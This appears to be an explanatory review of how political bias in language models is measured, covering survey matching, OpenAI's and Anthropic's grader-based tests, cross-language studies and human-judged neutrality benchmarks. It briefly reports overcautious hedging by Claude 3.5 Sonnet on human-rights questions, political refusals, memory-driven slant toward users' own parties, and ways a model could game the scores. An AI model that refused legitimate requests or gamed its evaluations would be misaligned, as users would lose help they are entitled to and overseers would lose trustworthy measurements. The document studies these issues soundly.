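Wang found that averaging the real survey results of a country's neighbours gave a better estimate of its average answer than either of two AI models did. The neighbours' average was closer on 41 of the 42 questions, with a typical error of about 6% of the scale, compared with 18% for the better model. That model also ranked countries backwards on 11 questions, including whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On ten of those, a higher number meant less of what the question asked about, and the prompt gave only the numbers. Labelling the ends of the scale in words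 largely fixed the problem, so some of the model's apparent ignorance about countries came from the unlabelled scale.

### Replacing people with simulated participants

Simulated participants are fast and cheap, so a company could ask a model to play a thousand pensioners and vote on its chatbot's answers instead of recruiting older people as HUMAINE did. None of the three studies simulated votes on chatbots, but they give little reason to trust such a panel. It would probably understate how much pensioners differ from one another and might misrepresent their preferences as a group.

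*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, on how closely they reproduced a set of survey data, and even the best fell short of human respondents. It scored 0.81, compared with 0.82 for a conventional statistical model fitted to other respondents and 0.89 for real answers from the people whom the models were simulating. Most of the models got the direction of the main effects right, so the study recommends them for pilot work but not for replacing a human sample.

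The evidence is better for some narrower uses. Wang cites a study in which GPT-4 predicted the effects of treatments in 70 American survey experiments. Predicting that a message will raise support for a policy doesn't require knowing who holds which opinion. Wang also cites simulations of individual people, based on interviews with them or on their own survey answers. These simulations matched the participants' answers 82% to 86% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time, such a simulation would match them about two thirds of the time. But this method requires interviewing or surveying real people first, so it extends a human sample rather than replacing it.

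In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that the remaining problems are solvable and suggest richer prompts and training on social-science data. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* compared 15 models with seven real surveys and found preliminary evidence that specialized training helps. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) accept such fixes for exploratory research, but point out that making simulated people more lifelike doesn't provide the statistical guarantees researchers usually need to confirm a finding.

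AI evaluators could sensibly use simulated participants to test a questionnaire and fix confusing questions before asking people. Without that last step, even an accurate simulation of Kenyans' opinions would leave Kenyans out of the evaluation. The Pew Research Center has experimented with AI estimates but doesn't report them as findings. It says that they tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement, and that even if they improve, the point of polling is to ask real people.

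### Multiple-choice answers and open-ended ones

Another objection is that a model's multiple-choice answers may not predict what it will write, even if it fills in surveys perfectly. People ask chatbots to explain an issue or help write a speech, and rarely ask them to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree".

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested language models with the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Ten of the 12 earlier studies that gave models the quiz instructed them to pick an option. Without that instruction, GPT-4 never gave a valid answer. Models usually replied that they had no opinions, and often then gave arguments for both sides.

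The researchers then asked two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, for short texts such as blog posts that took a clear position on each statement. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed in the open-ended one. Mistral 7B did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement, so part of the change may come from a general tendency to agree with quiz statements, whatever their politics.

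Small changes in wording also affected the results. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement moved its position on the quiz's map by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the quiz on similar grounds, citing evidence that models lean in the same direction on many different political questionnaires. This is good reason to think the quiz measures something stable, but it isn't evidence about open-ended writing if the other questionnaires also make models choose from a list. Newer models may be more consistent than the old ones Röttger and colleagues tested, but an evaluator can find out only by testing both formats. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the way people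 will use them and limiting the conclusions to that use, so a newspaper that wants help with editorials should test how models write editorials.

### Why matching may be the wrong goal

If a survey measured a model's opinions perfectly and they differed from the public's, there would be some reason to worry. A model that gives millions of people the same opinion could narrow the range of views in a society, and no company has a mandate to replace the public's opinions with its own.

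But the majority can be wrong. In 1958, only 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people. A model that matched public opinion then would have supported such marriages in one answer out of 25. Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA "a probe rather than a benchmark" because a perfect match with some groups would include racist views. Durmus and colleagues likewise decline to say how closely a model should match any country. Even so, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes both teams' datasets as widely used benchmarks.

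What people believe also differs from what they want an assistant to say. Someone who thinks sex before marriage is wrong may not want a health chatbot to tell their daughter so when she asks about contraception. A loyal Republican may want a chatbot that doesn't tell anyone how to vote. Opinion polls measure people's views on subjects like abortion or taxes, but not how they want a machine to discuss these subjects with strangers. Researchers have begun to ask people about models' answers, for example with OvertonScore and definitions of neutrality based on readers' approval.

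### Three kinds of pluralism

If matching isn't always the goal, evaluators need to decide what a model should do when people disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims. A model with Overton pluralism presents all the reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. A model with steerable pluralism can faithfully adopt a particular perspective on request. A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

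| Aim | "Should the death penalty be legal?" | Where it suits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Every reply sets out the main positions | Advice on questions without an agreed answer | Deciding which views are reasonable |
| Steerable | A user asks for a Catholic case against it and gets one | Personalized writing help, debate practice | Avoiding stereotypes and deciding which perspectives to refuse |
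| Distributional | 60% of replies say yes if 60% of the population does | Simulating a population, piloting a survey | Choosing the population; harmful views appear as often as people hold them |

OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA mainly test the distributional aim, which is an odd aim for an everyday assistant. If 60% of people support the death penalty, a model that matched them would tell six in ten users that it should be legal and the rest that it shouldn't. Each user would get only one side, chosen at random. Sorensen and colleagues say such randomness is unsuitable where a model's behaviour must be tightly controlled, as in customer support.

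The aim also affects whether a change in a model counts as damage. Sorensen and colleagues found that training models to be helpful and safe usually moved their survey answers further from people's. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the Jensen-Shannon distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53. This makes the model worse for simulating Americans, but it matters little to someone who wants balanced explanations, because the survey answers don't show whether the model can explain both sides.

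An Overton test would instead start from a list of reasonable views. Suppose there are four, and a reply presents three of them plus one unreasonable view. The reply covers 75% of the reasonable views, and 75% of the views it presents are reasonable. In a steerability test, judges would decide whether a reply follows from the requested perspective. People who hold that perspective are well placed to judge, since they can recognize a caricature of themselves.

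The result of an Overton test depends on who writes the list of reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. They call it correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree. Both definitions therefore rely partly on public opinion. By the popularity criterion alone, support for interracial marriage might not have counted as reasonable in 1958. The definition lets evaluators add restrictions, for example to exclude dangerous answers, but their own values then determine what is excluded. If the list is too generous, the model may present a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, though they note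 that this was difficult to get models to do in 2024.

The aims can also conflict. A model that sets out both sides every time can't say yes in 60% of its replies and no in 40%. But a developer can pursue different aims for different tasks. A city council planning a tram line might want a chatbot to explain the main arguments to residents, help an opponent write a letter of objection, and predict the result of a survey of residents. Each task needs its own test, and good scores on the first two wouldn't show that the prediction could replace the survey.

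## How do AI companies' tests define political bias?

In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias that uses open-ended requests instead of survey questions. In both tests, a model grader scores the replies. Each company wrote its own definition of an unbiased answer rather than trying to match public opinion. A model can do well by one company's definition and badly by the other's.

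### OpenAI's test

OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default, with the user free to steer it. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the company's test of this goal, which uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. OpenAI took some topics, such as immigration, from the platforms of the major US parties, and others, such as parenting, from cultural disputes.

Each topic has five questions. One is neutral, one leans liberal and one leans conservative in calm language, and the other two lean the same ways in charged language. On immigration, the charged liberal question includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". OpenAI decided which questions count as neutral or calm, and people could dispute some of its labels. For example, the calm conservative question is about the costs of "an open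 US border", which implies that the border is open.

The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, looks for five kinds of bias. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of bias | What the grader penalizes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's political view, beyond disagreeing about facts | Putting the user's word "invaded" in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Amplifying the user's political stance | "It's even worse than you think" |
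| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own | "I would close the border" |
| Asymmetric coverage | Favouring one legitimate view when the user hasn't asked for one side | Listing the costs of immigration and none of the benefits |
| Political refusal | Declining to answer without a valid reason | "I can't discuss immigration" |

The grader scores each kind of bias and gives the reply a final score from 0 (no bias) to 1. OpenAI also wrote a reference answer to each question as an example of objectivity, and used these answers to develop and check the grader. OpenAI describes the scoring as strict, and even the reference answers don't score zero. This makes a low score hard to interpret. If the reference answers averaged 0.03, for example, a model that scored 0.05 would be almost as objective as OpenAI's own examples.

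Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models of the time scored about 30% lower. All of them did well on neutral and calm questions and worse on charged ones, and charged liberal questions worsened their performance more than charged conservative ones. The models rarely refused or dismissed users. Their most common faults were giving opinions, covering only one side and escalating.

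OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all replies showed any sign of political bias. Most replies aren't about politics, so this figure would be low even if political replies were often biased. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75% of US conversations with its chatbot, Claude, touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the same share of ChatGPT's replies were political, 0.01% of all replies would be about 0.17% of the political ones, which is still a low rate.

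### Anthropic's test

OpenAI's grader judges one reply at a time, whereas Anthropic's compares two. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including funny stories and evaluations of evidence. The prompts in each pair make the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as a persuasive essay for each party's healthcare policy.

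The company's aim is even-handedness, which means giving both sides help of equal quality. Ideally, Claude could describe each side's views in a way that side would recognize and support. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores three things:

- **Even-handedness:** whether both prompts get helpful replies with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether a reply acknowledges the other side, for instance with a caveat or a counterargument.
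- **Refusals:** whether the model declines the request.

Anthropic treats even-handedness as the main measure. These were the results in November 2025, for models that their makers have since replaced.

| Model | Even-handedness | Replies that acknowledged opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Outside the top four |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
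| GPT-5 | 89% | Outside the top four |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

The models rank differently in the two columns. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on even-handedness but below Llama 4, the least even-handed model, on acknowledging opposing views. Anthropic first published a figure of 28% for Sonnet 4.5 on acknowledging opposing views, which would have put the model below Llama 4, and corrected it to 35% eleven days later.

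The two measures can give different results. A model that writes equally strong persuasive essays for both sides is even-handed even if the essays contain no counterarguments, and such essays may be exactly what users wanted. A model could also raise its score for including counterarguments by adding "critics disagree" to every essay, without treating the two sides any more equally.

Differences in system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before each conversation, also weaken the comparison between companies. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with theirs, and Claude's included instructions to be balanced on politics, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness, so GPT-5's 89% may not match what ChatGPT users saw.

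Anthropic's even-handedness scores have since risen close to the maximum. In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from requests for funny political stories and requests to convince the user of something. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, says in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) that Anthropic reported 99% for three newer models in October, and that the site found no margin of error for that figure.

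The test can barely distinguish between models that score this high. The difference between 98.3% and 99% is about nine of the 1,350 pairs. Trends in the scores since 2025 are also hard to identify, because Anthropic updates the test and warns that an older model's results can differ between system cards.

A high average can also hide failures on the topics people care about most, because every pair counts equally. A model that was even-handed on 140 topics and failed every pair on the other ten would score 93%, even if those ten included abortion and immigration and made up half of what users asked about. Anthropic suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by their current importance to the public.

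### One pair of prompts in both tests

OpenAI's two charged questions about the border could also be a pair in Anthropic's test, because they take opposing sides of the same issue. The table shows how the two tests would probably treat four invented pairs of replies.

| Replies to the two questions | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| Each reply passionately agrees with the user | Both biased, for escalation, personal opinions and one-sided coverage | Even-handed, but neither reply acknowledges opposing views |
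| Each calmly sets out the main arguments | Both close to objective | Even-handed, and both acknowledge opposing views |
| Both are calm and balanced, but the liberal gets four detailed paragraphs and the conservative gets three short bullet points | Both close to objective | Not even-handed |
| Both refuse to answer | Both biased, for political refusals | Two refusals, and not even-handed because neither reply helps |

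In the first row, the model tells everyone they're right. It treats liberals and conservatives the same, so it passes Anthropic's main measure, although it might leave both groups more convinced of what they already believed. In the third row, the conservative gets a worse answer, but OpenAI's grader wouldn't score either reply as biased on its own. OpenAI also compares average scores for liberal and conservative questions, but that wouldn't reveal the difference if both replies scored close to zero.

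The verdicts would change if the users had asked for persuasive essays. OpenAI's rule about one-sided coverage doesn't apply when the user asks for one side, so two passionate essays might be acceptable. Many of Anthropic's prompts are requests like this. A news website that wants a chatbot to answer readers' questions would therefore learn more from OpenAI's test, and a school debating club would learn more from Anthropic's.

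### When the evidence is unequal

Equal help is easiest to define when people disagree about values. A skilled writer can produce equally good essays for and against admitting more immigrants, because the case for each side depends heavily on what the writer thinks is important. Equal help is much harder to define when the dispute is about a fact and the evidence favours one side.

Suppose one user asks for research supporting the claim that humans have caused most recent global warming, and another asks for research supporting the claim that they haven't. An honest model would give the first user plenty of strong evidence and tell the second that there is very little. But Anthropic's grader checks whether the evidence in the two replies is similarly strong, so it could mark this pair down. To be sure of passing, the model would have to leave good evidence out of one reply or exaggerate weak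 evidence in the other.

In its guidelines, Anthropic tells Claude to be factually accurate and to give several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. However, none of the test's three measures covers accuracy. A model that invented one convincing study for each side could get full marks for even-handedness.

OpenAI's definitions leave more room for cases where the evidence favors one side. The rule against dismissing users makes an exception for factual disagreement, and the rule about coverage applies only where there are several legitimate viewpoints. OpenAI still has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, just as someone has to list the reasonable answers in a test of Overton pluralism. It does so through its reference answers and its instructions to the grader.

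For factual questions, requiring the same standard of evidence for both sides would make more sense than requiring the same amount. Test-makers could choose some facts that are awkward for liberals and some that are awkward for conservatives, then check whether the model is equally direct about both. A model that plainly tells a sceptical conservative that humans are warming the planet should just as plainly tell an environmentalist who opposes nuclear power that coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear does. Neither fact settles what energy policy should be, so the model should still give equal help to people who want arguments for or against a carbon tax.

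### What agreement between graders shows

Both tests depend on a model to recognize bias, so Anthropic checked whether other graders would reach the same verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human raters agreed with each other only 85% of the time in a similar evaluation, and Anthropic concluded that models were substantially more consistent than human raters.

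Some of this agreement would happen by chance. The six models in the 2025 comparison averaged about 90% on even-handedness. If two graders each passed 90% of the pairs at random, they would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so 92% is only about 10 points better than chance. The human figure is hard to compare with it, because people graded different pairs and may have passed a different share of them.

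More importantly, graders can agree with one another and all be wrong. AI models learn from much of the same text, and Anthropic's graders followed the same written instructions. If they all considered "undocumented immigrant" neutral and "illegal alien" loaded, they would agree about replies that many conservatives find slanted. Human raters may agree less because they're careless, but also because they have different politics and notice different things. In that case, their disagreement helps show whether people see the replies as fair, and using a more consistent grader would hide it. In other tests, experts or members of the public judge fairness directly.

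The graders' disagreements also followed a pattern. An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude's grades with GPT-5's on a sample of 250 prompts. Their even-handedness grades differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 passed some pairs of replies that Claude failed. In some of these, one reply sounded neutral but avoided the request, for example by saying only that the issue is complex. In others, both replies were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. The two graders were in effect using different definitions of even-handedness, so Llama 4's score of 66% depends partly on Anthropic's choice of grader.

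In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) found an even larger effect. They adapted Anthropic's method and had three models from different developers grade the same pairs of passages. The share rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%, depending on the grader. The top four models in Anthropic's comparison differed by much less, scoring from 94% to 97%.

All three graders found the most uneven pairs on gender, immigration and climate change, and each of the 11 models tested did worst on these topics. The grader that the researchers adopted rated between 60% and 75% of pairs on these topics as even-handed, compared with more than 82% on each of the other eleven topics. In uneven pairs, the passage supporting the position was the better one 11.5 times as often as the passage opposing it.

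On climate change, the stronger evidence for human-caused warming may not explain this, because the prompts asked for passages supporting or opposing "environmental policies", which people can oppose without disputing the science. Some prompts may also have made the opposing side unusually hard to write because they used broad phrases such as "gender policies" and "migration flows" instead of specific proposals.

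### The same topics in 16 languages

OpenAI developed its test on American English and says that early results suggest its main kinds of bias are consistent across regions. It concludes that the framework probably works globally, but gives no figures. Anthropic acknowledges that its test mostly concerns US politics and doesn't assess performance elsewhere.

In the main experiment in *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas and colleagues tested 11 models from five countries in 16 languages on 14 topics, including democracy, religion and public transport. For each combination, they asked the model for ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. They converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a simple classifier to tell the passages in favour from those against. They then used the classifier to see where the neutral passages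 fell between the two sides, and called the neutral passages' average position the neutral point.

For example, when asked for a neutral article on immigration, a model might write one that is closer to its own case for immigration in Thai than in English. The method doesn't require anyone to define the political centre, because it compares each model only with itself.

The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in neutral passages came from each source. The last column shows the shares in the middle column multiplied by 12%, the proportion of the total variation that was systematic.

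| Source of variation | Share of systematic variation | Share of all variation |
|---|---|---|
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 62% | 7.4% |
| Topic | 26% | 3.1% |
| Model | 12% | 1.4% |
| Differences between passages with the same model, language and topic | Not systematic | 88% |

Language mattered about five times as much as the choice of model, but both effects were small compared with the differences between individual passages. Those differences barely changed when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' writing, so they came mostly from the prompts. Some of this is unsurprising, because one prompt might request a news article about the economic side of immigration and another an editorial about a different side.

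A single reply is therefore a poor guide to how a model treats a topic. OpenAI's test has five questions per topic and Anthropic's has an average of nine pairs, so their overall scores are much more reliable than their results on any one topic would be.

No language leaned the same way on every topic. Almost all the effect of language depended on the topic, so two languages could be far apart on democracy but close on energy. The pattern was similar across models. The average of ten models predicted the eleventh's results fairly well, with a mean correlation of 0.61.

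This similarity could come from the models' shared training text or from the prompts. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to translate the phrases once and gave every model the same translations. If the Greek word for "regarding" sounded slightly approving, for instance, it would have affected all 11 models. To estimate how much such details matter, the researchers compared prompts with different synonyms within one language. Changing the synonym moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, changing the language moved it by 0.284, and changing the model moved it by 0.085. Translation could explain a good part of the language effect, though probably not all of it. A second, independent set of translations would give a better estimate.

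Human ratings supported the measure only moderately. Three raters read passages in four of the 16 languages, and their ratings of individual passages correlated with the classifier's at about 0.34, compared with 0.64 between raters. Agreement was better for topic averages, which are closer to what the main results use.

These findings are consistent with OpenAI's statement. Models might give personal opinions or one-sided answers in every region, as the company says, and still lean further to one side of a topic in Thai than in English. That statement supports using the same list of faults in other countries, but not assuming that a model's American score applies there.

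Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a local test made for the Swedish election. Researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 Swedish issues, such as whether to nationalize schools. They classified about 148,000 texts as positive, negative or neutral and compared them with the parties' positions. Most models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok differed significantly on migration, crime and gender.

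Grok's difference does not necessarily conflict with the small effect of model choice in *Clash of Languages*, which also included a version of Grok. The Swedish researchers compared the models with political parties, while Amayuelas and colleagues compared each model with its own arguments. A model can write neutral articles that fall halfway between its own two essays and still side with one party when a user lets it choose the position.

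The Swedish comparison also relies on a third idea of neutrality, closeness to the middle of the party system. That middle moves, so if every Swedish party became stricter on migration, an unchanged model would start to look left-wing.

### The same question from different users

The prompts in both companies' tests don't include any user's history. Many real users have a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, so two people who type the same question can get different answers.

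The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from an experiment with ChatGPT's memory feature. In the last days before the 2026 US midterms, 160 people in five states asked the same election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two model graders, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated how far each answer favoured either party without being shown whether memory was on.

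With memory on, answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. ChatGPT made outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized.

Anthropic's test can't detect this effect, because both prompts in a pair come from the same blank account. OpenAI's sample of real traffic may include personalized replies, but a grader that reads them one at a time would be unlikely to detect such a small shift. Detecting it requires comparing replies to many Democrats and Republicans who ask the same question, or to test accounts with different political histories.

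## Who should judge whether a political answer is neutral?

Both companies' tests use a model to judge whether an answer is neutral by the company's own definition. Several research teams have asked people instead, but they disagree about which people to ask. One team had ordinary Americans compare answers for slant, and another asked people whether an answer included their own view. A third recruited journalists and policy experts to write editorial standards, and a fourth looked for answers that people on both sides of an issue would approve of.

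### Can any answer be neutral?

Perhaps no answer can be fully neutral, whoever judges it. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that the moderate position between left and right is also a political position. Declining to take a side helps whichever side is already stronger. Even the aim of treating views equally depends on values such as tolerance, which some political movements reject. Neutrality is also hard to check, because nobody can foresee all the effects of an answer or be certain of its makers' intentions. AI adds technical obstacles, since models learn from slanted text and from human raters with their own opinions. Their output is also partly random, so a model that is neutral on average will sometimes produce a slanted reply.

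These arguments show that no answer is neutral by every standard, but some answers are much more slanted than others. Fisher and colleagues accept this, citing the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it. In a single reply, a model can refuse, give related information without answering, set out all the reasonable views, or take a side and label the reply as biased. Across all its replies, a system can treat every user alike or mirror each user's politics, and its developer can publish its known leanings. The eighth way is to offer many models with different leanings, so people can choose among them.

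Some standards of neutrality conflict. The Algorithms+Elections Project found that ChatGPT's memory feature shifts answers slightly towards the user's own party. This violates the standard of treating users alike, but weakly meets the standard of mirroring their views.

Choosing an approximation also takes political judgement. Fisher and colleagues decided that the models they tested should give several views on questions of political opinion but a direct answer to questions about universal human rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views on 68.8% of the human-rights questions, and the researchers considered this overcautious. A government that rejects some of those rights might have called the same replies balanced. Fisher and colleagues suggest that developers publish a "political nutrition label" describing a model's leanings, with separate versions for different countries, instead of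 competing for a single score.

### Readers who compare two answers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall treated slant as something readers perceive. They put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models and showed 10,007 Americans the answers side by side, without the models' names. The participants made 180,126 judgements, or 18 each. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views.

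Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that on 18 of the 30 questions, participants saw almost all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in models from seven. In one answer that participants saw as left-leaning, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

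In an experiment described in *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), liberals and conservatives were both worse at detecting biased wording in statements that matched their own politics. Democrats might therefore be expected to miss a slant in their favour, so the fact that they saw one is more convincing.

Perceived slant shows only which party an answer seems to favour. A refusal may favour neither party, so a model could score very well without helping anyone. Tone can also affect the result. When the researchers told models to be neutral, participants saw less slant and trusted the answers more. These answers used words such as "balance" and "complex" more often, and some gave strong arguments for both sides, as a Google model did on the death penalty. The ratings can't show how much of the improvement came from better arguments and how much from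 sounding careful.

### People who hold each view

An answer can also seem neutral because it leaves most views out. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OvertonScore, which measures how many views an answer includes. A response meets the standard of Overton pluralism if it presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The people who hold a view decide whether the response represents it.

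The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans through Prolific to match the population's age, gender, ethnicity and party support. Each participant took three of the study's 60 questions. For each one, they wrote a short statement of their own view and rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 for how well each represented it. They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants. Software grouped people who had voted alike, and the researchers treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group rated that answer at least 4 on average.

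coverage = number of viewpoints covered / number of viewpoints found

A model's OvertonScore is the average share of viewpoints its answers cover across all the questions. On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. If an answer covered only the view that stricter laws would reduce violence (held by 61% of participants) and a mixed view (held by 5%), its coverage would be 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by how many people hold it, and would give this answer about 0.66.

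The eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Together, they covered only 69% of the viewpoints. On the weighted version, seven of the eight did worse than a hypothetical model that satisfied only the largest group on each question.

This method avoids a major difficulty of other Overton tests because nobody has to list the reasonable views. But it replaces reasonableness with popularity, and it measures popularity in a small sample. About 60 people answered each question, so roughly three of them held the mixed view on gun control. Another three people might have rated the answers differently, or not formed a group at all.

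The score also doesn't directly penalize a model for including views it should have left out. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends pairing coverage with validity, the share of an answer's views that people support or consider defensible.

Coverage and apparent neutrality may conflict. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with the slant ratings for the seven models and 15 questions that both studies included. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to look more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most viewpoints on these questions and ranked second for slant. The pattern makes sense if readers see an unfamiliar view as a sign of bias, but with only seven models, a correlation this size could easily be due to chance.

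The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the participants' ratings. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, but they replaced people's ratings of only one model at a time and kept those of the other seven. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have ranked first of the eight by predicted score alone, though it ranked seventh by people's ratings.

### Experts who write the rules

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue that non-specialists can't reliably judge answers that require expert knowledge, such as an analysis of a geopolitical crisis. Their organization, Forum AI, asked senior journalists, policy experts and former intelligence officials to explain how they judge AI answers, and turned their explanations into editorial standards. Other specialists used the standards to label answers, and senior experts settled disagreements.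 The team then adjusted an AI judge until it closely reproduced the experts' labels. Hall also co-wrote the slant study.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting benchmark, which has 3,135 prompts about politics and current events. The benchmark's standards first sort prompts by type, because what counts as neutral depends on the request. The examples here are invented.

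| Type of prompt | Example | What a neutral answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | "Write a speech against a carbon tax" | Argues the case; a refusal fails |
| Loaded | "Why does the mayor want to ban all cars?", when the mayor doesn't | Corrects the premise without swinging to the other side |
| Normative | "Should the minimum wage go up?" | Presents the debate without steering the user |
| Open-ended | "What makes immigration policy so hard?" | Describes real complexity, without using "nuance" to disguise a one-sided answer |

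Factual questions are another type. The standards also penalize answers that treat strong and weak evidence as equal, and Anthropic's measure of even-handedness might encourage such answers.

Two experts separately applied the standards to about 160 test answers. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The AI judge's verdicts matched the experts' final labels well, with an F1 score of 0.86 (F1 measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1).

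This shows that experts can apply the rules consistently, but not that the rules are right. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that experts' intuition is reliable when they work in a predictable environment and get feedback on their judgements. A doctor often learns whether a diagnosis was correct, but while an editor hears complaints about an article, no later event proves that it was neutral. The *NewsBench* experts agreed much less about whether factual claims were true (an alpha of 0.39) than about neutrality, so high agreement doesn't require an objectively correct answer.

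The result may also depend on who is on the panel. Forum AI looks for experts with varied professional and intellectual backgrounds and has a bipartisan advisory board. When experts still disagree after a larger group has discussed a case, the majority decides. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that an equally qualified panel might have set different standards, and that giving each answer a single label hides real ambiguity. They plan to record disagreements among experts in future. Forum AI keeps its full flowcharts and test prompts private, which stops developers from training models on the prompts but also prevents outsiders from checking how the rules treat a particular issue.

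### Opposing sides that both approve

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral answer as one that gets as much approval as possible from opposing groups while keeping the groups' approval balanced. The researchers chose this definition because they think society needs some widely used AI models that people on all sides trust, just as a mediator tries to keep the trust of both sides in a conflict.

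The definition has two steps. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the two sides' approval of an answer y, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first step keeps only the answers on the Pareto frontier, P. An answer is on the frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The second step picks the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides, which the researchers call the point of maximum equal approval:

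y* = argmin |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, over all y in P

Here "argmin" means the answer with the smallest gap. Suppose a question about gun control has four possible answers.

| Answer | Approval from side 1 | Approval from side 2 | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes |
| B | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.03 | Yes |
| C | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.33 | Yes |
| D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | No |

Both sides approve of answer D equally, but both prefer B, so D isn't on the frontier and B wins. Without the first step, the most neutral answer could be one that everybody disliked equally.

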